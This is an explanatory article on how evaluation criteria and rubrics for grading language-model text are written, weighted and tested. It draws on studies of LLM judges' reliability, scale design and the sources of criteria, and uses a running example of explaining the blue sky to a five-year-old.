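# Evaluation criteria for generated text: how they are written, refined, merged and split

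## Criteria, rubrics and judges

Evaluation criteria for generated text are the qualities, such as accuracy or clarity, that people and programs use to grade a language model's writing. Each criterion has a name and a plain-language description of what it covers. Developers use the scores to compare models, find faults in prompts (the written instructions a model receives), and provide a reward signal when training models.

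A criteria set is a group of criteria applied together to one kind of text. A rubric is the whole grading instrument, consisting of the criteria set with its descriptions, its score levels (the steps of each scale) and the weights that determine how much each criterion counts. Many papers, however, call each criterion a rubric. A judge is a language model that does the grading.

Suppose that a developer wants a model to explain scientific facts to children of about five. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *EvalLM*, used a task of this kind to demonstrate a tool for writing and applying criteria. The developer might start with four:

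- Accuracy: the explanation gets the science right.
- Engagingness: the explanation holds a child's interest.
- Simple Words: the explanation uses words that a young child knows.
- Child-Friendly Language: the wording suits a young child.

### Why open-ended text needs criteria

A program can check a sum against its one right answer, but there is no single right way to explain why the sky is blue. Older automatic metrics therefore compared the output with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both count the words and word sequences that the two texts share.

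Word overlap with a reference text can be a poor measure of quality. For example, the reference might be "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and the air scatters the blue part most." An explanation that compares blue light to a bouncy ball in a room full of chairs may well be better for a child, though it shares hardly any words with the reference. Replacing "blue" with "red" in the reference changes only one word but makes the sentence false.

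More reference answers would help a little, but Kim and colleagues considered a sufficiently complete collection nearly impossible to make for open-ended tasks because the range of valid outputs is so large. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in a benchmark of 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. One question is about an idiom that literally means "may God whiten your face" and is a high compliment. A good answer can explain the compliment in many ways, and the researchers call BLEU and exact matching meaningless for such explanations. They had native speakers break each correct answer into separate points, and human graders checked the models' responses against each point.

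Another way to grade without an answer key is to show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Public "arenas" rank chatbots by these votes. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, criticizes the votes as coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. A developer learns which answer won, but not whether it won on substance or style.

### From classrooms and questionnaires to judges

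Rubrics come from teaching. *A review of rubric use in higher education* gives a common definition, in which a rubric lists what counts in an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor. Teachers mostly reserve rubrics for demanding work such as a persuasive essay, according to ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*; a multiple-choice test doesn't need one. Part of their appeal is consistency, since studies tend to show that rubrics can help graders interpret a student's performance in fairly similar ways.

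Educators also introduced the distinction between holistic grading, which gives one overall score, and analytic grading, which scores each criterion separately. A 2020 guide from HEQCO, Ontario's higher-education quality council, draws partly on a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby and recommends neither for every purpose. Analytic rubrics are often more accurate for finding one student's strengths and needs, while holistic rubrics seem easier and cheaper for large assessments where only population-level results matter. Even when criteria are scored separately, a grader's general impression may influence all the scores (the halo effect).

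Evaluation criteria also draw on questionnaire design. Psychologists measure things that can't be observed directly, such as mental workload, by asking several questions and combining the answers. Kim and colleagues saw a parallel between these questions and evaluation criteria, and modelled parts of EvalLM on how psychologists develop questionnaires. Questionnaire designers ask trial respondents to think aloud, which exposes confusing questions. EvalLM's judge similarly explains its scores, so a developer can notice when it has interpreted a criterion in an unintended way. Questionnaire designers also ask outside reviewers to criticise the questions, and repeat the measurement to check whether the answers are consistent.

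Judges that read a written standard came into use around 2023, when models such as GPT-4 became capable enough to grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the methods by how finely they divide quality. MT-Bench (2023) is holistic, meaning that the judge gives an overall verdict on a chatbot's answer. G-Eval (2023) is analytic, with criteria and evaluation steps in its prompt. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), its developers reported a better correlation with human ratings of summaries. HealthBench (2025) uses single yes-or-no points, with 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 medical conversations. The categories are not sharply separated; the survey classes PRBench as analytic, although its designers required true-or-false criteria that each cover one aspect.

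The vocabulary of classroom testing applies almost unchanged to evaluating generated text. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) compares the response to the student, the rubric to the test, and the judge to the scorer.

### From an output to a total score

For the children's explanations, grading with a judge runs as follows.

1. The developer writes the task: "Explain to a five-year-old why the sky is blue."
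2. A language model produces an output.
3. A program assembles a prompt for the judge from the task, the output and the criteria. In EvalLM each criterion takes up one line, with its name, a colon and its description.
4. The judge returns a score for each criterion. EvalLM's judge first explains how well the output satisfies the criterion, then extracts the passages that bear on the point, and only then gives a score out of 10.
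5. A program weights the scores and combines them into a total.

Implementations differ at almost every step. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that a judge can take one text at a time, a pair or a longer list, and can work with or without a reference answer. EvalLM's judge takes two outputs together, and the system alternates their order because judges frequently favour whichever comes first. It shows the developer how often each of two prompts won on each criterion, without combining the results into a total.

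Where there is a total, the usual formula is a weighted mean:

total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sᵢ is the score on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion and n is the number of criteria. The following example uses invented scores for two explanations of why the sky is blue. Explanation A reads "Sunlight comprises many wavelengths, and atmospheric molecules scatter the shorter, bluer ones most." Explanation B reads "The sky is a great big mirror, and it shows us the blue sea!"

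| Criterion | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 2 |
| Engagingness | 6 | 6 |
| Simple Words | 4 | 9 |
| Child-Friendly Language | 4 | 9 |
| Total, equal weights | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| Total, Accuracy weighted 3 and the rest 1 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The false explanation wins when the criteria have equal weights, but tripling the weight of Accuracy reverses the order without changing any criterion's score. Weights express a judgment about what matters, and that judgment can be wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics and found 10 that put more of the score on the less essential requirements. They used a language model to simulate the panel of experts that judged which requirements were essential, so the count depends on how reliable those judgments are.

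For pass-or-fail criteria, sᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Many rubrics also deduct points for errors. PRBench's experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. To keep the weights consistent, they chose a verbal grade of importance before the number. One of their negative criteria penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues add up the weights of the points that a response gets right, subtract the penalties for the errors it introduces, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. The result can be negative; GPT-5.6 scored −44.8% on one question, which the researchers regard as a fair mark for a misleading answer. Akyürek and colleagues clip PRBench's overall scores to the range from 0 to 1.

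*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that a rubric's complexity and the method of combining scores both affect how closely automated judges agree with human graders.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science, provides two tests for any grading instrument. A rubric is reliable if repeated or independent gradings of the same text agree, and valid if its scores measure what they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link each property to a kind of error. Random error makes results vary from one application to the next, which reduces reliability, while systematic error pushes results in one direction, which reduces validity.

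If the developer defines Simple Words as "no word has more than six letters", any two graders who can count will agree on every text, and the same judge will give the same result each time. The criterion is almost perfectly reliable, but it is a poor measure of whether a five-year-old knows the words, because it passes "photon" and "quark" and fails "elephant" and "butterfly". A criterion cannot be valid without being reliable, because scores that change from one grading to the next cannot support a sound conclusion about the text. Aich and colleagues give the standard formulation that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

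Judges show the same gap in experiments. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges in four domains with two kinds of small edit. Some edits changed only the surface of a text, such as its register, and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed the quality being judged and should have affected it. Among judges with a steadiness of at least 0.90 under surface edits, steadiness was 0.945 and responsiveness to real changes was only 0.319. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying a rubric's wording without using human grades as a guide made judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

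Researchers usually check validity by comparing a judge with human graders. On 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 between two experts. This is good evidence that the judge can replace an expert on those criteria, but weaker evidence that the criteria are the right ones, since the judge and the experts applied the same list. Chehbouni and colleagues add that human ratings are an unreliable standard when researchers gave the graders vague instructions or none.

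A low reliability figure can reflect the responses being scored rather than errors by the judge. KR-20, a classical reliability statistic, measures how consistent a test's items are with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a case in which KR-20 was 0.52, which would suggest a mediocre judge. A scorer that made no errors would have produced the same value, because it depended largely on which responses were in the collection.

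### What a good set looks like

Rubric writers usually want their criteria to cover everything that matters, to be distinct from one another, and to be individually clear and atomic. An atomic criterion tests one thing, so a text cannot meet part of it and fail the rest. Language models are now given the same requirements when they write criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces a prompt for generating a "concise, complete, and orthogonal" set, normally of five to seven criteria. Orthogonal means that each criterion tests a separate quality or a separate way of failing.

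Coverage matters because a judge that keeps to the rubric gives no credit for qualities the rubric omits. For example, "The sky is blue on sunny days" could score well on Accuracy, Simple Words and Child-Friendly Language without explaining why the sky is blue.

Criteria should be distinct because two that measure the same quality count it twice. Akyürek and colleagues forbid repetition so that a model does not lose points twice for one mistake. Overlap is hard to avoid even when people look for it. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues required criteria without overlap, yet they concede that two of their own error types, "Ambiguous Framing" and "Language Mixing", overlap in concept, and they had to choose where to draw the boundary.

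A criterion must be clear for different graders to apply it in the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues traced one criterion, fluency, through several papers that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries. The original instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences, rated from 1 to 5. One later paper used a scale of 1 to 3 and added spelling, punctuation and word choice, and another gave the judge no definition. PRBench's rules guard against such inconsistency by requiring that most readers would agree on whether a response satisfies the criterion, and that the criterion contain all the information a grader needs.

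The developer's four criteria have two weaknesses when measured against these demands. One is that Simple Words and Child-Friendly Language seem to overlap. An explanation full of words like "wavelengths" will probably lose points on both, and together they make up half of the equally weighted total in the table above. If the developer replaced them with a single language criterion and kept the scores of 4 and 9, Explanation A would average 6.3 and Explanation B 5.7, so the true explanation would win without any change to the weights. The two criteria might still differ for some sentences, such as "You are too little to understand light", which uses simple words but is hardly friendly to a child.

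Engagingness has a different weakness in that it looks broad. A lively comparison, a question to the child, a joke and a short story could all count towards it. Two graders who both read the description correctly might give a 9 and a 5 to the same explanation if it had a charming story but no question for the child.

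## Writing one criterion: its name, description and score levels

A judge given only "the explanation gets the science right" cannot tell whether a simplification counts as an error, or how many points to deduct for one wrong detail. A fuller criterion spells this out before grading starts. The table below shows how the developer might write out Accuracy for the question about the blue sky.

| Part | Entry for Accuracy |
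|---|---|
| Name | Accuracy |
| Description | What the explanation states about the science is true. A simplification counts as true unless it gives the child a wrong idea of the cause, which is that air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the red part. Ignore word choice, liveliness and length. |
| Scale | Graded from 1 to 5, with 5 the best |
| Level 5 | Every scientific statement is true. |
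| Level 4 | The cause is right, and the only errors are in side details. |
| Level 3 | The cause is right, but the account of how it works contains an error. |
| Level 2 | The cause is wrong, but another statement about light or air is true. |
| Level 1 | The cause is wrong, and no other statement about light or air is true. |
| Example | "The sky is a great big mirror, and it shows us the blue sea!" scores 1. |
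| Condition | Applies if the explanation gives a cause; otherwise it counts as 0. |
| Sign | Reward |
| Weight | 3 |

The description defines what the quality includes and excludes. Its last sentence matters as much as its first, because a judge that lowers the Accuracy score for long words is grading Simple Words a second time. The description also includes the right answer, so the judge doesn't have to work out the physics itself.

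A criterion's scale determines which answers the judge may give. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that allows three kinds of scale: yes or no, ordered levels, and unordered categories. Each level or category has a value between 0 and 1, so scores from criteria with different scales can be combined into one total. The description of each level gives the judge something to look for in the text, and a graded example shows how one level is applied.

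A condition sets what happens when a criterion doesn't apply to a text. In Autorubric, the judge can mark a criterion as impossible to assess, and the developer decides beforehand whether to leave it out of the total, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. This choice can change which text ranks higher. For example, "The sky is blue on sunny days" gives no cause, so the judge can't assess its Accuracy. Suppose it scores 3 for Engagingness and 9 on each of the two language criteria. If the program leaves Accuracy out, the total is 7.0 out of 10, more than the 6.8 the true explanation earned with the same weights. If Accuracy counts as zero with its weight of 3, the total is 3.5.

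A criterion's sign determines whether a "yes" is good, as for a reward, or bad, as for a penalty. For example, a "yes" to the penalty "The explanation contains a false statement" means that the fault is present and lowers the score. Only the program that adds up the scores uses the weight, so the judge doesn't need it.

Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues also mark whether each criterion has a clear right answer or calls for judgment, and whether a response must state the point outright or may imply it. The second distinction would be useful for explanations for children, which often use comparisons. For example, a story about blue light bouncing around like a ball implies scattering without naming it.

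### Why a name is not enough

For decades, researchers who evaluate generated text used names without definitions. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 578 papers from the field's two main specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. They found 165 papers that used human evaluation, with 478 evaluations in total, each of a single quality. For each evaluation, they recorded the quality's name, its definition and the question put to the graders, and described in their own words what the researchers had apparently measured. They then grouped the evaluations that seemed to measure the same thing.

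The papers used 204 names for 71 different qualities. They also used the same name for different qualities. Papers that reported results for "readability", for example, did not all mean the same thing by it, so a reader could not safely compare their scores. The papers gave no definition of the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations, omitted the graders' question or prompt in 311, and did not name the quality in 98.

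The figure of 71 is approximate. When Howcroft and colleagues tested how consistently they sorted evaluations into groups, the nine annotators reached an agreement of 0.12 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five who agreed best with the rest reached 0.25. The team attributed this partly to the missing definitions and partly to annotators assigning one name to several groups. Specialists with the whole paper in front of them often couldn't agree on what a criterion had measured, and a judge usually has less information because it is given only the prompt.

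*Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found more than 27 criteria in its collection of chatbot papers. Fluency was the second most popular, but nearly half of the papers that used the name were measuring grammaticality or naturalness. The difference affects scores because a reply can be grammatical and still not sound like something a person would say.

Some of the same researchers tried to fix the vocabulary. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) proposed a classification system for working out which evaluations are comparable, and the twenty-year survey used it to organise its 71 qualities. In 2024, Belz and others followed it with QCET, a taxonomy with 111 standard criteria at its most specific level. It first divides criteria by what a grader must compare the text with: nothing else, the input, a target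 output, or something outside all of these. For example, a grader can judge grammaticality from the text alone but must check the accuracy of the children's explanations against an outside standard, the physics of light.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) applied the QCET taxonomy to papers from 2020 to 2025. It collected 7,418 different strings naming criteria and used a language model to assign them to QCET's categories. It also added six criteria for qualities that the original list did not cover, bringing the total to 117. Many of the strings are presumably variants of one another, so their number overstates the variety of qualities, but it does suggest that standard names had not displaced those that researchers made up themselves.

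Language models learned from this same literature, so they may interpret a familiar criterion name in a way the developer did not intend. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to grade the summaries in SummEval for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched human scores for a different quality more closely than human scores for the same quality. Its explanations also included remarks about qualities other than the one it was grading. GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, had similar problems.

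Hu and colleagues described fluency at several levels of detail to study the effect of the wording. The simplest version defines it as "whether the target is fluent", which adds nothing to the name. A longer one lists misspellings, wrong tenses, repetition and missing parts of sentences. Another describes each score from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues cite the study as evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, particularly for popular criteria. A criterion therefore needs a full description, but that doesn't guarantee the judge will use it. The study's judge models are now old, and newer ones may follow the description more closely.

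"Engagingness", for example, is a familiar name, but in chatbot research it usually concerns adults in conversation, and the developer has a five-year-old in mind. "Keeps a five-year-old listening" is clumsier but may bring fewer outside associations.

### Rules for authors

Benchmark builders who hire many people to write criteria have published rules for them. One of the fullest lists comes from Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. Experts wrote rubrics for 528 of the problems, with a median of six criteria each. Four of the rules concern the wording, and each comes with a bad and a good example:

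| Rule | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Calculates the length of side AB. | Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters. |
| Clear and specific | The response is clearly formatted to be easy to read. | Uses a bullet-point list. |
| Atomic | One criterion for both the name of the god of war (Ares) and his parents (Zeus and Hera) | Two criteria, one for the name and one for the parents |
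| Mutually exclusive | Bob is the victim. Larry killed Bob. | Bob is the victim. Larry was the killer. |

In the last row, "Larry killed Bob" also identifies the victim, so a response that got the victim wrong would lose both points. Other rules require criteria to stay true over time, be quick to check, and rest on facts and official sources instead of opinion. Together, the criteria must cover the whole ideal response, and ideally there should be between 5 and 20 of them.

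These rules have drawbacks. "Uses a bullet-point list" is easier to apply than "easy to read", but a readable response with a numbered list or three short paragraphs would fail it. The author has gained reliability by measuring something narrower, as the developer would by defining Simple Words by the number of letters. The atomic rule also doesn't specify where to stop dividing. The corrected example about Ares still puts two parents into one criterion.

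Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues likewise require atomic criteria that cover the correct answer without overlapping. One of their examples is a Saudi word of praise that means both well-mannered and socially intelligent, which models tend to reduce to "good" or "nice". Under these rules, an author would write separate criteria for manners and social intelligence, and a response that said only "nice" would fail both.

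The two sets of rules differ on whether a criterion can require judgment. GIM requires criteria that a grader can verify as facts. The Saudi benchmark also allows criteria that require judgment, such as whether the tone is natural, and labels them as such. Its largest category of errors, misleading or unclear framing, is also the one it describes as most dependent on the evaluator. For the children's explanations, GIM's rule would allow Accuracy and probably exclude Engagingness. A developer who followed it strictly would have a more reliable rubric, but one that ignored whether children enjoy the explanations.

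Authors do not always manage to keep their own rules. One GIM problem asks for an explanation of the infinite monkey theorem in exactly 100 words at each of five levels, from child to expert. Its first criterion reads "Explains the theorem to a child in exactly 100 words." That tests two things, the level and the length. According to the commentary on the problem, models typically achieve one at the expense of the other, which is exactly the case in which a combined criterion gives an unclear result. GIM's judges can award a fraction of a point, so a half-right answer need not get all or nothing, but the score doesn't reveal which half was right. (Whether judges are more accurate on atomic criteria is a separate, experimental question.)

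Another problem is to write a paragraph about polymer chemistry to a friend who was once offered a PhD in the subject. One criterion is "Avoids focusing on scientific basics or unnecessary detail." It combines two faults and leaves the judge to decide what counts as "unnecessary". Four leading models averaged only 0.10 on this problem. The problem's authors attribute this to models patronising the friend. They may be right, but with a criterion this loose, it is hard to rule out strict grading as the cause.

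### Choosing a scale and describing its levels

A yes-or-no criterion usually produces more exact agreement than a graded one, partly because there are fewer ways to disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch built a test set of 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, it matched the label exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. On response length, the one unordered criterion, it matched 81% of the time, but it detected only 14% of the responses that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too brief.

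The test set contains only one yes-or-no criterion, so it can't show which kind of scale is best. The ranking of the criteria also depends on the agreement statistic. Naturalness, a graded criterion, had the highest agreement of the six when the researchers corrected for chance and gave credit for near misses.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested both longer descriptions and the number of levels. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the text takes the place of the student, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The model assumes that every text has an underlying quality θ, and that the probability of a score of at least k is

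P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the text quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. α measures how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones.

The researchers ran each judge with four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A steady judge should behave the same way under all four. For each version, they used the fitted model to measure how much the estimated quality varied among texts with the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of the four measurements by their mean to get C_V. A lower C_V means a steadier judge, and they accept values up to 0.10. They also used the model to calculate ρ, the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.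 They look for a ρ of at least 0.70.

They tested the longer descriptions on TopicalChat, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, using seven judges from four model families. The short definition of engagingness is whether the response is "interesting or dull". Under the detailed one, generic, minimal or boilerplate replies score low, and replies with useful information and thoughtful elaboration score high. With the detailed description, C_V for engagingness fell from 0.52 to 0.16 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.10 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.16 to 0.23 for the larger Qwen3 model. When the judge was also prompted to reason before scoring, GPT-4o improved again to 0.06, while GPT-4o-mini went from 0.17 to 0.39. Detailed descriptions made judges steadier in most cases, but there were enough exceptions that developers should check the judge they use.

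Steadier grading is also a limited gain. The detailed descriptions hardly changed ρ, and this part of the study did not compare the judges with people. The new wording may even have changed which quality the judges were grading, since a reply can be informative without being interesting. A child, for example, might well find "thoughtful elaboration" dull.

To test the effect of the number of levels, Choi and colleagues replaced the original three-level scales with five levels and then seven. They describe the gain from five levels as modest, although ρ for engagingness rose from 0.70–0.87, depending on the judge, to 0.91–0.94. Seven levels brought no steady improvement, and ρ for naturalness with Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 0.94 to 0.81. The comparison of three levels with five is less certain because the prompts printed in the paper ask for scores from 1 to 5 in the instructions but from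 1 to 3 in the output format. Five levels is still a reasonable default for a graded criterion, provided that its author can describe five distinct levels. If a grader can't tell the descriptions of two neighbouring levels of Accuracy apart, the extra level adds only noise.

Graded examples sometimes help a judge and sometimes make it worse. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on university students' chemistry answers, which human graders had marked against yes-or-no criteria. Five examples with correct verdicts raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong. In an older experiment by Hu and colleagues, examples made GPT-3.5 worse. Its average correlation with human scores on SummEval was 0.52 without examples, 0.37 with one and 0.49 with five. An example also has a length, a style and a subject, and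 a judge may go by those instead of the feature the author meant to show.

### The direction of the numbers

If a judge followed the written levels perfectly, the numbers attached to them would only be labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scales, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A program then converted the reversed scores back. On a five-level scale, it subtracted each score from 6, so a 1 became a 5.

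Judges also change some scores when they grade the same text twice with the same prompt, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers therefore ran the normal rubric a second time and calculated

deficit = (agreement between the two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a converted reversed run)

A deficit of zero means that reversing the scale changed no more scores than repetition did. The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks, for a total of 35 pairings. The deficit was zero in one pairing and positive in the other 34. In 30 pairings it exceeded 0.02, the margin they treated as large enough to matter.

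On SummEval, reversing the score scale affected Gemma 4 more than GPT-5.4. In two runs on the normal scale, Gemma 4 gave the same score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%. After reversal, agreement with the original scores fell to 80.8% for Gemma 4 and 81.9% for GPT-5.4, drops of about 17 and four percentage points. Without the repeat run, the two judges would have looked equally robust. Reversal also changed which system came first for two of the seven judges on BiGGen-Bench, a collection of varied tasks with a separate rubric for each.

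BiGGen-Bench describes every score from 1 to 5, whereas the SummEval prompts described only the lowest and highest. Deficits appeared on both, reaching 0.242 and 0.249 for the worst judge, so describing every level does not remove a judge's biases about numbers.

The size of the deficit seemed to depend on the quality being judged. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers hypothesize that criteria are more robust when judges can check the text against something external. If so, Accuracy should be affected less than Engagingness, particularly when its description includes the correct cause. Some results don't fit this hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had its largest deficit on consistency, and safety was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench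 even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

As a remedy, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues averaged the normal score with the converted reversed score. Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 pairings, usually by a small amount. Much of that gain may come from grading twice. They also compared the mixed average with two normal runs and with two reversed runs in 20 pairings, and it was not clearly better than both in any of them.

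## Where criteria come from, and why grading changes them

The easiest source of criteria is the task description. A language model can break "Explain to a five-year-old why the sky is blue" into parts and turn each part into a criterion: the text gives an explanation, it is about the colour of the sky, and a five-year-old could follow it. These criteria are nearly always relevant, but they cover only what the developer put in the instruction. Here, the developer didn't specify that the explanation should be true.

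*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways model-written criteria can fail. The set may omit an essential criterion, so that a factual error goes unchecked, or a criterion may be so vague that a wrong answer meets it. For example, an answer saying that the sky is a mirror reflecting the sea would meet the criterion "The text explains why the sky is blue". Many requirements are also implicit. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither.

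A list from earlier work can fill some of these gaps. The four qualities in SummEval, or the standard names in the QCET taxonomy, would remind the developer to check accuracy. But criteria meant for every text don't fit any one text closely. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this with HealthBench, whose criteria come at several levels of detail. Judges received a good and a bad answer to the same medical question, along with either no criteria, five general ones such as completeness, criteria from a pool of 37 that many questions share, or physicians' criteria for that question. They picked the good answer most often with the question-specific criteria. With the general ones, both answers often passed and tied. The test probably overstates the advantage of the specific criteria, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions. Still, the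 developer can tailor a general criterion to the question, as the description of Accuracy does by stating the actual cause of the blue sky.

### Experts and lay users

People can supply criteria that neither the instruction nor a standard list contains. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models. The lay users had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three tasks in one of the two fields, such as advising someone on breakfast cereal or giving a student a hint about an equation. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the task alone, then about fifteen minutes reading three model outputs and adding or revising criteria. The models followed the same two steps.

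For the cereal task, one dietitian required cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugars and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model wrote a criterion for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars and their potential impact, which repeats the subject of the task but doesn't specify what a correct assessment would be.

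Each group missed some kinds of criteria. Before they saw any outputs, the dietitians wrote none about layout or whether the advice was understandable. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about understandability. The lay users wrote criteria about layout from the start, but none about the safety of diets in either phase. The models never required the response to ask the person a question, whereas the dietitians began with an average of 2.6 such criteria. If the task were to explain why the sky is blue, a physics teacher might object to an explanation that calls the air blue, while a parent might notice that a child won't know what "scatter" means.

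These averages are rough because each group had only five people per field. The comparison used 2024 models with deliberately minimal prompts, so it may understate what a model can do with better instructions. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether any group's criteria produced better scores.

The main obstacle to using experts is the time it takes. *PaperBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate research papers. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the replicated paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. A rubric and its notes took many tens of hours on average. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, regard this effort as a limit on how far such benchmarks can grow, and they evaluate rubrics that models write for the same kind of task.

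### Advice from the web and from other rubrics

Much expert advice is already published. EvalAgent, a system from Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), collects this advice and turns it into criteria. For the children's explanations, it would work roughly as follows.

1. A model writes search queries about the skill that the task requires, such as "how to explain science to a young child". A search for the task itself would mostly find explanations of the sky, with little advice on how to explain things.
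2. The system runs each query, and the model scores the pages it finds for expertise and relevance. It keeps the best five.
3. The model answers the query from each page separately and summarises the answers as one list per query.
4. It combines the lists, keeping points that only one of them contains, and rewrites the general advice as criteria for this task.
5. It ranks the criteria by relevance.

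A query about writing fight scenes, for instance, led to a guide that recommends varying the pace, and the system turned this into a criterion about pacing and rhythm. Few people would derive that from the instruction alone. Wadhwa and colleagues asked human annotators how obvious and how useful the criteria from several sources were:

| Source of the criteria | Average number | Obviousness (0 to 1) | Usefulness (1 to 3) |
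|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the instruction | 6 | 0.96 | 2.94 |
| A model asked for a long list | 30 | 0.78 | 2.67 |
| Web advice | 22 | 0.58 | 2.46 |
| Human-written or human-checked | 9 | 0.73 | 2.69 |

The web criteria were the least obvious and the least useful on average, although their average of 2.46 is still well above the midpoint. They did identify things that models tend to leave out. GPT-4o's first drafts met 57% of the web criteria and 78% of the human ones, and its revised drafts met 90% and 92%. Some web criteria were sensible but impossible for the models to meet, such as a request for charts from a model that could only write text.

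Web advice about a type of writing rarely covers the details of a particular instruction. On three datasets, criteria drawn from the web alone matched an average of 50% of the human criteria, compared with 62% for a model asked for 30 criteria. The two together matched 74%, with about 55 criteria per task. A model asked for 60 criteria without web search reached 69%, so the search contributed about five percentage points. Fifty-five criteria are too many for a task such as a short explanation for a child, so a developer who collects candidates this way has to condense them afterwards.

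Dhole and Agichtein's system, RubricRAG, borrows from existing rubrics instead. Given a new medical question, it searches a collection of questions with physician-written criteria for the 20 most similar ones. It then gives a model those questions and their criteria as part of a prompt to write criteria for the new question. The researchers compared the results with physicians' own criteria for the new question. They counted a physician's criterion as missed if none of the model's criteria reached 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and a model's criterion as invented if it matched none of the physicians' at that level. Retrieval reduced the missed criteria from 56% to 41% and the invented ones from 56% to 42%. It also made the model's criteria more repetitive, as the share of pairs that were more than 0.2 similar rose from 13% to 17%.

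In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do about complications. The physicians' criteria covered how staff would arrange a transfer and what to do if the umbilical cord came out first. Without retrieved examples, the model wrote mostly general criteria about urgency and warning signs. With them, it added practical steps for the transfer, but it also wrote one criterion rewarding advice to transfer and another penalising its absence.

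Without examples, the model also gave negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as avoiding home treatment without professional care. The judge adds up the points of every criterion that a response satisfies, so a response that satisfied all ten would gain 17 points and lose 17, scoring zero. With retrieved examples, only one of the five negative criteria had this error. Such errors may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 on the criteria written without examples and 0.37 on the physicians' own. A person could easily catch them by reading the list once.

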